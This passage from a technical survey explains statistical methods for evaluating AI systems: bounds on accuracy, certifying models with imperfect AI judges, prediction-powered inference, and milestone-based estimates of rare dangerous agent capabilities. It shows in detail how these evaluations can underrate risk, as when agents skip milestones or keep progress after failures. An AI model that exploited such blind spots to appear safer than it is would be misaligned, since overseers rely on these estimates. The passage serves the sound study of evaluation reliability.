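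Feldman and Cousins anticipated the complaint. They recommend that experimenters who see fewer events than the expected background also publish their experiment's sensitivity, the average limit that repeated experiments would give if there were no real signal. With 2 events and an expected background of 3.5, the limit is 2.7 and the sensitivity is 4.6. In the sixteen-option example, a system with zero accuracy would get an upper limit of 0.78 on average. A reader who sees a limit of 0.32 beside that figure can tell that the sample was unusual. *Another Look at Confidence Intervals* replies that it isn't clear how to combine the two numbers.

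### Certifying a model with an imperfect judge

A bound can also become a pass-or-fail test. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) use an AI judge to test whether a language model's failure rate is below a set limit. They assume the rate is at or above the limit, and certify the model only if the judge's marks would be unlikely under that assumption. People and the judge both mark a small calibration set, and the judge alone marks a much larger one.

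Suppose the limit on the model's failure rate is 10%, and people have marked 200 outputs. The judge flagged 18 of the 20 failures and 9 of the 180 acceptable outputs, so its estimated sensitivity is 90% and its estimated false-positive rate is 5%. If the model's failure rate were exactly 10%, the judge should flag 0.9 × 10% + 0.05 × 90%, or 13.5% of outputs. To keep the chance of wrongly certifying the model to 5%, the flagged share must be at least 1.645 standard errors below 13.5%. If the judge marks another 10,000 outputs, that cutoff is 10.8%.

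An evaluator who treated the judge's error rates as exactly known would set the cutoff at 12.9% and certify unsafe models too often. About 79% of the variance comes from estimating the false-positive rate on 180 acceptable outputs, and only 4% comes from the sample of 10,000, so more judge marks would hardly reduce it.

The test assumes that the human marks are correct, that both sets are random samples from the same population, and that the judge errs at the same rates on both. Even then, the guarantee is weaker than the Clopper–Pearson one. According to the paper's abstract, the test controls false certifications in finite samples, but the theorem allows an error rate of 5% plus terms that shrink as the samples grow. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their normal approximation may be poor when failures are rare or the calibration set is tiny, and they suggest Clopper–Pearson bounds as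 a future improvement.

One of their own examples shows how a small calibration set can make the test give the wrong result. A small model sorted posts into hateful and harmless and got 41% of them wrong, over the limit of 30%. People had checked 25 of its answers to calibrate the judge. By bad luck, the judge had flagged 9 of the 17 correct ones, so its false-positive rate appeared to be 53%. At that rate, it should have flagged 67% of the answers from a model at the limit. It flagged only 45%, so the test certified the model. The usual correction gives a failure rate of −17% for these figures. The evaluator should have seen from this impossible estimate that the calibration was wrong, but in the test it counted as strong evidence of safety.

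Across 1,000 simulated evaluations per setting, the test kept false certifications to about its 5% limit. This held for synthetic data, models that classify toxic comments and hate speech, and unsafe answers from Alpaca-7B. The test certified more of the acceptable models than a test based on the human marks alone when the judge was good, but fewer when the judge was poor.

Feng and colleagues derive the point at which the judge stops helping. Write L for the limit, R for the model's true failure rate, s for the judge's sensitivity and f for its false-positive rate. With large samples, the judge helps only if

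(s − f)² > [L²s(1−s)/R + (1−L)²f(1−f)/(1−R)] / [R(1−R)].

For a judge with a sensitivity of 90%, this works out as follows:

| Limit | True failure rate | Highest false-positive rate at which the judge helps |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15% | 7.9% |
| 10% | 5% | 2.2% |
| 2% | 1% | 0.45% |

The judge in the example above has a false-positive rate of 5%. By this formula, an evaluator should ignore the judge if the limit is 10% and the model fails 5% of the time. When failures are rare, almost any judge raises too many false alarms to be useful in this test.

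Other tests can make better use of a poor judge. Prediction-powered inference takes the failure rate in the human-marked sample and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's flag rates on the large and small sets. Some versions give the adjustment less weight when the judge's marks don't track the human ones, so a bad judge does little harm. In the experiments, these methods usually certified more acceptable models than Feng and colleagues' own test, which they defend as a way to diagnose the judge. No practical method matched a test given the judge's true error rates.

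### Too wide, and easy to misread

Bounds on weak signals are often too wide to use. Yin and colleagues give a general guarantee for the complementary-label estimator, which holds at any true accuracy. With 16 options and 30 labels, it puts the accuracy within 3.7 of the estimate 95% of the time, but accuracy only ranges from 0 to 1. Narrowing the margin to 0.1 would take about 41,500 labels. Much of this width comes from the method rather than the data. Defenders of bounds say the width only reflects uncertainty that a point estimate leaves out, which is a fair defence of the exact limit of 0.58 but not of the extra width in the general guarantee.

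Reporting a bound also requires choosing an error rate. The same three excluded picks give an upper limit of 0.44 at 90% confidence, 0.58 at 95% and 0.78 at 99%. The appropriate choice depends on how bad it would be to be wrong, for instance by releasing a dangerous system, and statistics can't determine that.

The most common mistake is to read a 95% upper limit as a 95% probability that this system's accuracy is below it. Empty intervals show why this is wrong. A method whose intervals contain the true accuracy at least 95% of the time can still produce an empty interval, which certainly doesn't contain it.

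A Bayesian credible bound can be read that way. With a uniform prior, the 95% credible bound on accuracy is 0.62 after three excluded picks, 0.53 after four and 0.46 after five. The range of accuracies it allows is never empty, and the bound tightens more slowly as the results become stranger.

*Another Look at Confidence Intervals* gives another argument for credible bounds. Suppose physicists expect 9 background events in a year but observe only 5. The standard 90% upper limit on the signal is 0.27 events per year, while the credible bound is 3.88. If they observe the expected 9 events in a second year, the standard limit rises to 1.06, so they seem to know less after doubling their data, whereas the credible bound falls to 2.95.

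Defenders of confidence bounds reply that a credible bound does not have a known error rate for each true value. If the system's true accuracy is 0.9, a single excluded pick puts the 95% credible bound below it, at 0.87, and a result at least this bad occurs 18% of the time. The error rate is lower at other accuracies and averages 5% if every accuracy is equally likely beforehand, but that won't reassure someone who rejects this prior. The gap between the actual and stated error rates can be much smaller. For a signal with an expected background of 3 events, Roe and Woodroofe found that 90% credible intervals contained the true value between about 86% and 96.6% of the time.

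Feldman and Cousins accept that scientists should probably think as Bayesians when they make decisions, but prefer confidence intervals for publishing results, since these don't depend on anyone's prior. They also recommend publishing the measured value and its standard error, even if the value is impossible, so readers can calculate whichever limit they prefer.

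## Sampling noise or wrong assumptions: evidence from AI judges

Unbiased, clipped, Bayesian and bounded estimates treat sampling noise differently, but they all rest on the same assumptions about the signal. Estimates from complementary labels assume that experts exclude wrong options at random and never exclude the right one. Estimates from an AI judge assume that it makes mistakes on this system's outputs as often as it did on the calibration set. If these assumptions are false, even the "unbiased" estimate is biased, and a larger sample reduces the noise but not the bias. The choice between the four therefore matters more if sampling noise is usually larger than the error from wrong assumptions. AI judges provide the best evidence on which is larger, because researchers can compare the estimates with answer keys or human votes.

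### When the judge's error rates are stable

Lee and colleagues derived a confidence interval for the corrected accuracy of an AI judge. Suppose the judge marks n outputs, and the calibration set has m₀ wrong answers and m₁ correct ones. The variance of the corrected accuracy A is then approximately

[p(1−p)/n + (1−A)² × specificity × (1−specificity)/m₀ + A² × sensitivity × (1−sensitivity)/m₁]/J²,

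where p is the share of outputs that the judge marks as correct. For a system with an accuracy of 20%, the specificity term has sixteen times the weight of the sensitivity term, so most of the calibration labels should go to wrong answers. Take the judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7, 1,000 outputs and 200 calibration labels. An even split gives a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, while using 172 wrong answers and 28 correct ones gives 5.7. Lee and colleagues choose the split after a small pilot.

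They tested the interval in simulations with this judge at 21 true accuracies. It contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, as intended. An interval around the raw score almost never did, except at a few accuracies where the judge's two kinds of mistake nearly cancel. They also used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two anonymous chatbot answers. With a tenth of the votes as the calibration set, the intervals for six models' win rates contained the true rate 95% to 99% of the time.

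These tests show that the interval accounts for sampling noise. They provide little evidence about wrong assumptions, because the calibration examples were a random part of the same data, so the judge's error rates on them were bound to match its error rates on the rest.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects for the judge's errors without using its sensitivity or specificity. Suppose a judge marks 42% of 10,000 outputs as correct. People and the judge then both mark another 100 outputs, drawn at random from the same system. People mark 22 of them as correct, and the judge marks 43. The judge's figure is 21 points too high on this sample, so PPI subtracts 21 points from 42% and estimates an accuracy of 21%. This estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, as long as the human marks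 are right and the 100 outputs are a random sample.

A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human marks and uses the judge only for an adjustment:

estimate = human share + λ × (judge's share on the large set − judge's share on the human-marked set).

In the example, this is 22% + λ × (42% − 43%). Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. If people mark m outputs and the judge alone marks another n, the value that minimises the variance is

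λ = [n/(n+m)] × A(1−A) × J/[p(1−p)],

which is about 0.39 here and gives an estimate of 21.6%. Evaluators have to estimate λ from the data, so PPI++ is only approximately unbiased.

J is in the numerator of this formula, whereas the judge correction divides by J. As the judge gets worse, λ approaches zero and PPI++ approaches the plain average of the human marks. The table shows the standard deviation of each estimate, in percentage points, for a system with 50% accuracy, 100 human-marked outputs and an unlimited number of judge marks.

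| Judge's sensitivity and specificity | J | Human marks alone | Judge correction | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.8 | 5.0 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 8.7 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| 0.55 | 0.1 | 5.0 | 50 | 6.7 | 5.0 |

With the middle judge, an evaluator would do better to ignore the judge than to use the judge correction. Lee and colleagues show that, if sensitivity and specificity are equal, their correction can improve on human marks alone only when both are above about 0.85. Even at 0.9, it does so only for accuracies between 17% and 83%.

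PPI++ also reduces the tradeoff between unbiased and plausible estimates. Ordinary PPI can give a negative estimate. For example, if people find no correct answers among 100, while the judge passes 8 of those and 5% of the large set, PPI estimates 5% − 8% = −3%. PPI++ would set λ to zero because the human marks don't vary, so it would estimate 0%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples PPI has a smaller variance than the judge correction for any imperfect judge that is better than chance, and that PPI++ with the best λ has an even smaller variance. In their simulations, when the judge had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6, the judge correction gave intervals roughly ten times wider than those from PPI++.

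They also compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with two OpenAI models as judges. The judges were poor, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. The calibration set was again a tenth of the votes, which came to 41 to 49 votes per pair of models.

| Method | How often 90% intervals contained the true win rate | Average width of interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge score | from 0% to nearly 100% | not comparable |
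| Judge correction | 100% | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| PPI | slightly over 90% | 0.35 to 0.44 |
| PPI++ | about 90% | 0.27 to 0.30 |

The judge correction's intervals were too wide to be of much use, since a win rate can only lie between 0 and 1. Without any judge, the standard formula gives an interval about 0.25 wide from the same 41 to 49 human votes. PPI++ did well here mainly because it did not rely on the judges, and the judges saved few human votes, if any.

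Merad, Martinon and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, report a similar test on a safety benchmark of 568 conversations between users and AI assistants. Experts marked about 52.5% of the conversations as risky, while an AI judge flagged about 65.5%. The judge's 13-point error was much larger than the 5-point standard error from using 100 expert labels alone. PPI++ with 100 expert labels gave intervals that contained the true rate as often as they should. The judge's marks had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts'. By the variance formula, combining them with 100 expert labels gives about the same precision as 140 expert labels alone.

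### Two assumptions that can fail

PPI needs the human-marked outputs to be representative of the outputs under evaluation, but the judge correction doesn't, because it uses only the judge's error rates. Lee and colleagues chose it for this reason, since evaluators often reuse one calibration set for later systems with different accuracies. Suppose the judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7 marks a system with 50% accuracy, but only 25% of the answers in the calibration set are correct. The judge passes 60% of the system's answers and 45% of the calibration answers. PPI subtracts the judge's 20-point overestimate on the calibration set and gives 40%, while the judge correction gives the true accuracy of 50%.

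The judge correction fails when the judge's error rates on the new system differ from those on the calibration set. An evaluator can't force these rates to match, so they have to check whether they do. PPI instead assumes that people mark a random sample of the new system's outputs, which the evaluator can arrange.

### A wrong winner on biology questions

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports this check for two small open models, Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. Both answered the 717 biology questions in the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Two AI judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether it led to the correct option. Fiedler used a random third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing. According to the answer key, Gemma 3 got 76.6% of the test questions right and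 Qwen 71.8%, so the true gap (Gemma 3 minus Qwen) was +0.048.

Fiedler estimated the gap in several ways. With shared calibration, the judge's error rates came from Qwen's answers only, as if Qwen were an older model that people had already graded and Gemma a new one. With separate calibration, the judge had different error rates for each model, which required twice as many labels. PPI++ used labels for both models' answers to half of the calibration questions, so it needed no more labels than shared calibration.

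| Method | Estimated gap, Mistral Large as judge | Estimated gap, Gemma 4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −0.127 (−0.173 to −0.079) | −0.115 (−0.165 to −0.063) |
| Judge correction, shared calibration | −0.330 (−0.493 to −0.194) | −0.218 (−0.341 to −0.117) |
| Judge correction, separate calibration | −0.002 (−0.635 to +0.528) | −0.066 (−0.641 to +0.346) |
| PPI++ | +0.149 (+0.059 to +0.237) | +0.137 (+0.042 to +0.224) |

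The raw scores gave the wrong winner, and with Mistral Large, the shared-calibration correction more than doubled the error. The corrected estimate's 95% interval was far from the true value and excluded a tie.

This happened because Mistral Large judged one model's answers much more accurately than the other's. It accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers in the calibration set but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Its specificity was low for both, at 0.395 for Qwen and 0.348 for Gemma. J was therefore 0.382 for Qwen and 0.094 for Gemma, a difference (Gemma minus Qwen) of −0.289 with a 95% interval from −0.456 to −0.125.

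When two models share a calibration set, specificity cancels out of the comparison, so the corrected gap is the raw gap divided by J. Here that is −0.127/0.382, or about −0.33. The correction enlarges the gap on the assumption that the judge's errors shrank a real difference, but this gap came from the judge's unequal treatment of the models.

Fiedler also derives the bias in the new model's estimated accuracy:

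bias = [A × (difference in sensitivity) − (1−A) × (difference in specificity)]/J.

A is the new model's true accuracy, each difference is the new model's value minus the old one's, and J comes from the old model. For Gemma 3, the formula gives [0.766 × (−0.242) − 0.234 × (−0.047)]/0.382, or −0.46. The estimate was 0.244, which is 0.52 below the true accuracy, so the wrong assumption accounts for nearly 90% of the error.

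Separate calibration removed the false assumption but left so much noise that, with a J of 0.094, the interval for Gemma's accuracy ran from 0 to 1.

PPI++ ranked the two models correctly but overstated the gap between them, and with Mistral Large as judge its interval narrowly missed the true gap. The cause seems to be an unlucky split of the questions. The published estimates imply that Gemma got about 81% of the calibration questions right and Qwen about 68%, a gap of 0.13. PPI++ gives little weight to a bad judge, so its estimate reproduced the gap in the human labels. When Fiedler doubled the number of labels by using every calibration question, the intervals narrowed around the same wrong value, and both excluded the true gap.

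PPI++ also loses its advantage if the evaluator borrows the human labels from another model. Fiedler proves that the estimate is then unbiased only if λ is 1/J, which makes PPI++ the same as the judge correction.

### Other subjects

Fiedler repeated the comparison on mathematics, law and engineering questions. With two judges, this gives eight comparisons in all.

| Method | Intervals containing the true gap | Width of intervals |
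|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 2 of 8 | 0.06 to 0.10 |
| Judge correction, shared calibration | 2 of 8 | 0.10 to 0.45 |
| Judge correction, separate calibration | 8 of 8 | 0.16 to 1.16 |
| PPI++ | 7 of 8 | 0.14 to 0.19 |

If sampling noise were the only source of error, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap. With shared calibration, three quarters of them missed it, so in most of these comparisons the wrong assumption mattered more than the noise. With separate calibration, noise was the main problem. The eight results aren't independent, because they involve the same two models and both judges marked the same answers. The judges were also weak, with J between 0.09 and 0.67, partly because they couldn't see the final answers.

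The mathematics results show how hard the problem is to notice. The models were practically tied, with a true gap of +0.003. Mistral Large had a J of 0.397 for Gemma and 0.516 for Qwen. The interval for the difference included zero, so an evaluator could have concluded that sharing the calibration set was safe. But the corrected gap was −0.089, with an interval from −0.156 to −0.030.

Fiedler recommends reporting the difference in J, but comparing sensitivity and specificity separately would have been more informative, because J depends on their sum and noise in one can hide a clear difference in the other. In mathematics, Mistral Large's sensitivity was 6 points lower for Gemma (interval 2 to 10). In engineering, its specificity was 16 points lower for Gemma (interval 7 to 25), although the interval for the difference in J again included zero.

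### How many labels a judge can save

Human labels make the estimate much less dependent on the judge, but they are expensive, and evaluators use judges to avoid that expense. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that no unbiased method combining a judge with n human labels can give a more precise estimate than n/(1−ρ²) human labels would give alone, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the true ones. PPI++ reaches this limit if the judge marks an unlimited number of outputs.

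They then considered a judge whose marks are right no more often than the model's answers are. In this case ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at best halve the number of labels needed.

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the judge grades 90 of those 100 answers accurately. In the best case, the judge rejects all 10 wrong answers and 10 correct ones. Even then, only half of the rejected answers are wrong. The squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the answers' actual correctness is 0.44, so each human label combined with the verdicts is as informative as 1.8 labels without them. If the judge also accepts some wrong answers, each label is less informative.

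In experiments on two benchmarks, MMLU and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues rarely found savings of more than half. The exceptions all involved the best models of the time judging much weaker ones. The limit doesn't apply if marking an answer is much easier than producing it. It also assumes that the method uses only the marks and no information about the questions.

A high agreement rate doesn't make the raw scores reliable either. A judge that agrees with the truth 90% of the time can overrate one model by 10 points and underrate another by 10, so raw scores can put two models in the wrong order unless their true accuracies differ by more than 20 points. They can even reverse the order exactly. Suppose the judge grades yes-or-no questions by comparing each answer with its own, and several models correctly answer every question the judge does, plus some it gets wrong. Each extra correct answer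 disagrees with the judge's and counts as a mistake, so the best model gets the lowest score.

### Complementary labels from real annotators

Yin and colleagues generated their complementary labels by computer, so their experiments couldn't show how people rule out options. *CAVA* (Mai, Lin and Nguyen, 2026) used four image collections for which crowdworkers had named a class that each picture didn't belong to. The workers named the true class by mistake in 2.3% to 4.8% of cases. They also named some classes much more often than others. In a collection with 20 classes, the number of labels per class ranged from 1,676 to 3,538, while random choices would have produced about 2,500 for each.

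Mai and colleagues wanted to find the mistaken labels before training a classifier. Their method compares each picture with a small set of correctly labelled ones and flags the picture's complementary label if it names the most likely class. They also estimated the method's precision, the share of flagged labels that are mistakes, without looking at the true classes of the flagged pictures. Like the accuracy estimator, this estimate assumes that valid complementary labels are spread evenly over the wrong classes.

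| Image collection | Source of labels | Estimated precision | Actual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | computer | 96.6% | 96.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | computer | 96.1% | 96.6% |
| CIFAR-20 | computer | 93.0% | 94.5% |
| CLCIFAR-10 | people | 71.7% | 87.1% |
| CLCIFAR-20 | people | 18.6% | 75.4% |
| CLMIN-10 | people | 42.4% | 73.0% |
| CLMIN-20 | people | 33.8% | 66.7% |

The estimate was within 1.5 points on the computer-generated labels but 15 to 57 points too low on the human ones. Mai and colleagues explain that people don't choose evenly among the wrong classes and make most of their mistakes on ambiguous pictures, so the formula overestimates how many flagged labels are valid. For their purpose, this error is conservative because it makes users less willing to trust the flagged labels.

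Errors of this kind would also affect an estimate of a system's accuracy. Suppose a share e of the complementary labels name the right option, and the rest are spread evenly over the wrong ones. For a system with accuracy A on questions with K options, the average estimate is then A + e(1 − KA). With 90% accuracy, 10 options and a 4% error rate, the average estimate is 58%, which is 32 points too low. The standard deviation from sampling would be only about 6 points with 1,000 labels.

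The bias is smaller if the evaluator picks the option at random before asking the expert, as Yin and colleagues propose. A fairly careful expert who fails to recognise the right option one time in ten would then lower the average estimate to 0.81, which is still a large error.

Uneven choices can also make the estimate too high. If people avoid ruling out plausible options, and the system's wrong answers are usually plausible, people will rule out those answers too rarely. If they do so half as often as the formula assumes, a system with 60% accuracy would get an average estimate of 80%, which would not look wrong.

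### Checking a particular evaluation

The most direct check is to have people label a random sample of the system's own outputs and compare the result with the estimate from the indirect signal. In the biology example, shared calibration put Gemma's accuracy at 24%, with an interval that ended at 44%. Thirty human labels would probably have exposed the error, because about 23 would have been "correct." Smaller errors require more labels. At an accuracy near 50%, 100 labels give a standard error of 5 points, so they reliably reveal only errors well above 10 points. With 400 labels, the standard error is 2.5 points. Evaluators can also use these labels in PPI++, which doesn't need the judge's error rates.

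Sometimes the outputs or the human raters in a study differ from those in real use. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) combines two corrections for this. One predicts human ratings with the help of an AI judge that plays people from different backgrounds, and the other reweights the study sample to resemble real use. The estimate is valid if either correction is good enough, but the evaluator still needs a reason to trust one of them.

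Without trusted labels, evaluators can't measure the error from wrong assumptions, but they can calculate how large a violation would change their conclusion. Suppose two models have corrected accuracies of 80% and 75%, and the judge has a J of 0.5. By Fiedler's formula, a difference of about 3 points in the judge's sensitivity to the two models could produce the whole gap. In Fiedler's data, the estimated sensitivity differed by more than that in seven of the eight comparisons, although sampling noise explains some of those differences.

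## Estimating capabilities that almost never show

With a few dozen human labels, an evaluator can often tell that an AI judge is wrong about a model's answers. Wrong assumptions are harder to detect when the behaviour almost never happens. Suppose an AI agent completes a dangerous task once in 10,000 runs on average. An evaluator who runs the task 100 times will see no successes 99% of the time and estimate a success rate of zero. In the other 1% of evaluations, the estimate will usually be 1%, which is a hundred times too high.

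If a model fails all 100 attempts at a task, its estimated success rate is zero. This estimate is unbiased, and it doesn't need clipping because zero is a possible success rate. But the evaluator would almost certainly also have got zero if the true rate were one in a billion. By the rule of three, 100 failures only show with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3%. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 failures in a row.

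Evaluators therefore look for methods that use information from failed runs. Their estimates have much lower variance but can be biased, and an estimate that is too low can make a dangerous system look safe.

### Multiplying the milestones

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two such methods in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). The milestone method divides a task into steps that the agent must complete in a fixed order. For each step, the evaluator starts the agent with the earlier steps already done, for example by copying in a human-written solution, and measures how often the agent completes that step. The product of these rates is the estimated success rate for the whole task.

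Suppose a task has three milestones and the agent passes each one 10% of the time, so its true success rate is 1 in 1,000. With 100 complete runs, the estimate is zero about 90% of the time and has a standard deviation of 0.32 percentage points. With 100 runs at each milestone, the estimate is almost never zero and has a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points. Both methods can take a similar amount of computation, because each of the 300 shorter runs covers only part of the task.

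*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale et al., 2024) proves that milestones never increase the variance of the estimate if the evaluator runs each one as often as they would have run the whole task. The proof's variance formula leaves out some small terms, but the result still holds when they are included. The estimate is also unbiased if the agent must pass every milestone in order and the prepared states are like those it would reach by itself.

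### Counting an expert's help

If the agent never gets past a milestone, the milestone estimate is zero as well. For this case, Phuong and colleagues proposed the expert best-of-N method. At each step, the language model writes N possible continuations. The evaluator ranks them by the probability the model assigned to each, and an expert picks the highest-ranked one that seems to make progress.

Picking the i-th continuation multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i+1)), which is 1/2 for the first, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. These factors sum to 1 over all ranks, so they work as a prior for where the useful continuation will be. An expert who picks the i-th continuation gives the agent log₂(i(i+1)) bits of help.

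Since no factor is larger than 1/2, the estimate for a five-step task can't exceed 1/32, or about 3%, even if the agent always succeeds without help. Højmark and colleagues point out that adding a trivial step, such as printing "hello world" after fixing a bug, halves the estimate but hardly changes the true success rate. With enough trivial steps, an easy task gets the same score as a hard one, so no formula can convert the score into a success rate.

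The method is a form of importance sampling, because the expert makes useful steps more common than they would be if the model acted alone. The factor should therefore be about equal to the share of continuations that make progress, or about 0.9 if nine in ten do. The method can also set the factor too high. If only one continuation in 16 makes progress but happens to be ranked first, the factor is 1/2 when it should be about 1/16.

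### Ten tasks with known success rates

Højmark and colleagues tested both methods on ten tasks, such as debugging a script or following clues through a series of folders. The agents used GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5-turbo. The researchers ran each complete task and each milestone 100 times, and started the later milestones from the agent's own successful runs instead of a human solution.

They graded the complete runs in two ways. Under strict grading, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted the right answer at every milestone in the set order. Under outcome grading, only the final answer counted. All figures in the table are percentages.

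| Task | Milestone estimate | Milestone upper limit (97.5%) | Success rate, strict grading | Success rate, outcome grading | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a program twice | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 3 | 0.8 |
| Debugging a script | 36.4 | 45.2 | 30 | 40 | 5.0 |
| Marathon pace to the Moon | 17.6 | 23.2 | 20 | 25 | 0.0 |
| Collatz sequence | 66.6 | 75.3 | 72 | 76 | 13.8 |
| Secret Santa puzzle | 31.7 | 39.8 | 38 | 48 | 1.7 |
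| Scavenger hunt | 39.2 | 47.7 | 46 | 79 | 0.4 |
| Food sales | 76.9 | 84.4 | 73 | 95 | 5.5 |
| Fibonacci number | 24.8 | 32.8 | 27 | 29 | 1.7 |
| Freon volume | 55.6 | 64.9 | 58 | 91 | 0.2 |
| Repeated doubling | 95.2 | 96.6 | 96 | 96 | 0.4 |
| Average | 44.4 | | 46.1 | 58.2 | 3.0 |

Under strict grading, only one of the ten success rates fell outside the milestone method's interval. Under outcome grading, seven did, all above the upper limit. Three of these misses (the marathon, Collatz and Secret Santa tasks) are small enough to be sampling noise in the 100 complete runs, but the other four are too large for that.

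Nearly nine tenths of the average underestimate came from assuming a single route to the right answer. Strict grading ignored agents that got there some other way, which lowered the average success rate by 12.1 points. The milestone estimates were on average another 1.7 points below the strictly graded success rates, because of the combined effect of the arithmetic, the starting states and noise.

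More runs can't remove this bias. Suppose the agent that passes three milestones 10% of the time each can also use a shortcut that works once in 100 runs. Its true success rate is about 1.1%, but the milestone estimate will settle at 0.1%, and the interval around it will keep narrowing. Højmark and colleagues chose tasks in which each step depends on the previous one, which favours the milestone method. They expect a larger bias on complex tasks such as debugging a large codebase, where an agent can fix the bugs in many orders.

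The expert best-of-N estimates were too low on every task and had little relation to the true rates. In the doubling task, the agent only had to submit 1, then double the number, submit the result and repeat. It succeeded 96% of the time, but the estimate was 0.4%, which is what the method would give for eight first choices in a row (1/256). The researchers had left failed expert runs out of the averages, which should have raised the estimates.

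Only the program-editing task had a low success rate, so the experiment provides little evidence about rare successes. The agent completed that task once in 100 runs under strict grading and three times under outcome grading, while the milestone method's upper limit was 0.3%. If the true rate were 0.3%, 26% of such experiments would have at least one success, so the strict result is no evidence against the method. But only 0.4% would have three or more, as happened under outcome grading.

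### Forty failures, four answers

Phuong and colleagues tested two of Google's models, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra, on a task called "Implement paper", which has four milestones. They ran each model ten times at each milestone, and all forty of each model's runs failed.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Unbiased estimate | 0 |
| Posterior mean, uniform priors | about 1 in 20,700 |
| Published credible bound (97.5%) | below 1 in 2,700 |
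| Certificate (97.5% confidence), failure resets progress | risk under 1% for up to 169 attempts |
| Certificate (97.5% confidence), progress is kept | risk under 1% for up to 10 attempts |

The unbiased estimate is zero because every measured rate is zero. With a uniform prior, ten failures give a posterior mean of 1/12 for each milestone and (1/12)⁴, or about 1 in 20,700, for the task. This estimate depends heavily on the prior. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1. It gives 1/22 for each milestone and about 1 in 234,000 for the task.

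It also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the task. Under uniform priors, the posterior mean would be 1 in 430 million with eight milestones and ten failures at each, but 1 in 82 with eighty failures on the undivided task. The difference comes almost entirely from assuming that the agent has to pass eight separate obstacles and that its success rates on them are unrelated.

Phuong and colleagues' published credible bound of 1 in 2,700 uses the same uniform priors but is taken from the upper end of the posterior. This makes it more cautious than the posterior mean, but it depends on the same assumptions about the task.

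*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the record without a prior and is the source of the last two rows. If the agent passed each milestone 8.8% of the time, forty failures in a row would happen 2.5% of the time. Any set of four success rates with a larger product would make the forty failures less likely. So, with 97.5% confidence, the product is at most 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 16,600. This limit is about six times lower than the published credible bound, so avoiding a prior doesn't always give the more cautious answer.

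### What a failed attempt erases

A dangerous agent in the real world could try a task many times, so Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also calculate the chance that it completes the task within a given number of attempts. They count each try at a single milestone as one attempt.

If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs four successes in a row. In a series of B attempts, such a streak can start in B−3 places, so the chance of completing the task is at most (B−3)/16,600. This stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. A computer-assisted proof that accounts for the streaks more precisely extends the limit to 185.

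If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes in total. At 8.8% per attempt, its chance of completing the task is 0.8% after 10 attempts, 1.2% after 11, and over 99.9% after 169. The forty failures are therefore compatible with an agent that almost never completes the task in 169 attempts and with one that almost always does. Which is true depends on what happens after a failure, which the evaluation didn't measure. Agents often keep some progress, since saved files and opened accounts usually remain when a later step fails.

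Showing that an agent is safe also takes much more testing if it keeps its progress after a failure. Suppose an evaluator wants to show, with 97.5% confidence, that the risk over a million attempts is below 1 in 10,000. For a task with four milestones, this takes about 1,200 failures if each failure resets progress and about 16 million if progress is kept. The number of failures needed grows with the fourth root of the number of attempts in the first case and in proportion to it in the second.

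The certificate also depends on assumptions that forty failures can't test. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues assume that the agent can't skip a milestone or find another route, and this assumption caused most of the error in the ten-task experiment. They also assume that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in deployment than from the prepared state, whatever has happened earlier in deployment. This second assumption, which they call the transport assumption, fails if the agent learns from its earlier attempts or reaches states that are easier to continue from than the prepared ones.

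Multiplying milestone success rates also gives the wrong answer when the milestones share a cause of success. Suppose the agent has access to a certain tool in 5% of deployments, and every step succeeds with the tool and fails without it. An evaluator who tests the task's two milestones in separate runs will measure a 5% success rate at each and estimate 0.25% for the whole task. The true rate is 5%, because both steps succeed in the same deployments.

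Without assumptions about how the milestones depend on each other, forty milestone tests provide no more evidence than forty tests of the whole task, according to a 2020 result by Bishop and Povyakalo that Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite. The upper limit on the success rate would then be about 9% instead of 1 in 16,600, so the assumptions lower it by a factor of about 1,500.

### Rare outputs from small language models

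*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests estimates of much rarer events. It uses the outputs of language models, which take far less compute to sample than complete agent runs. Wu and Hilton fed three very small models, with one to four layers, random text of eight kinds, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of Python code. They asked how often a model would predict a particular next token (a word or part of a word).

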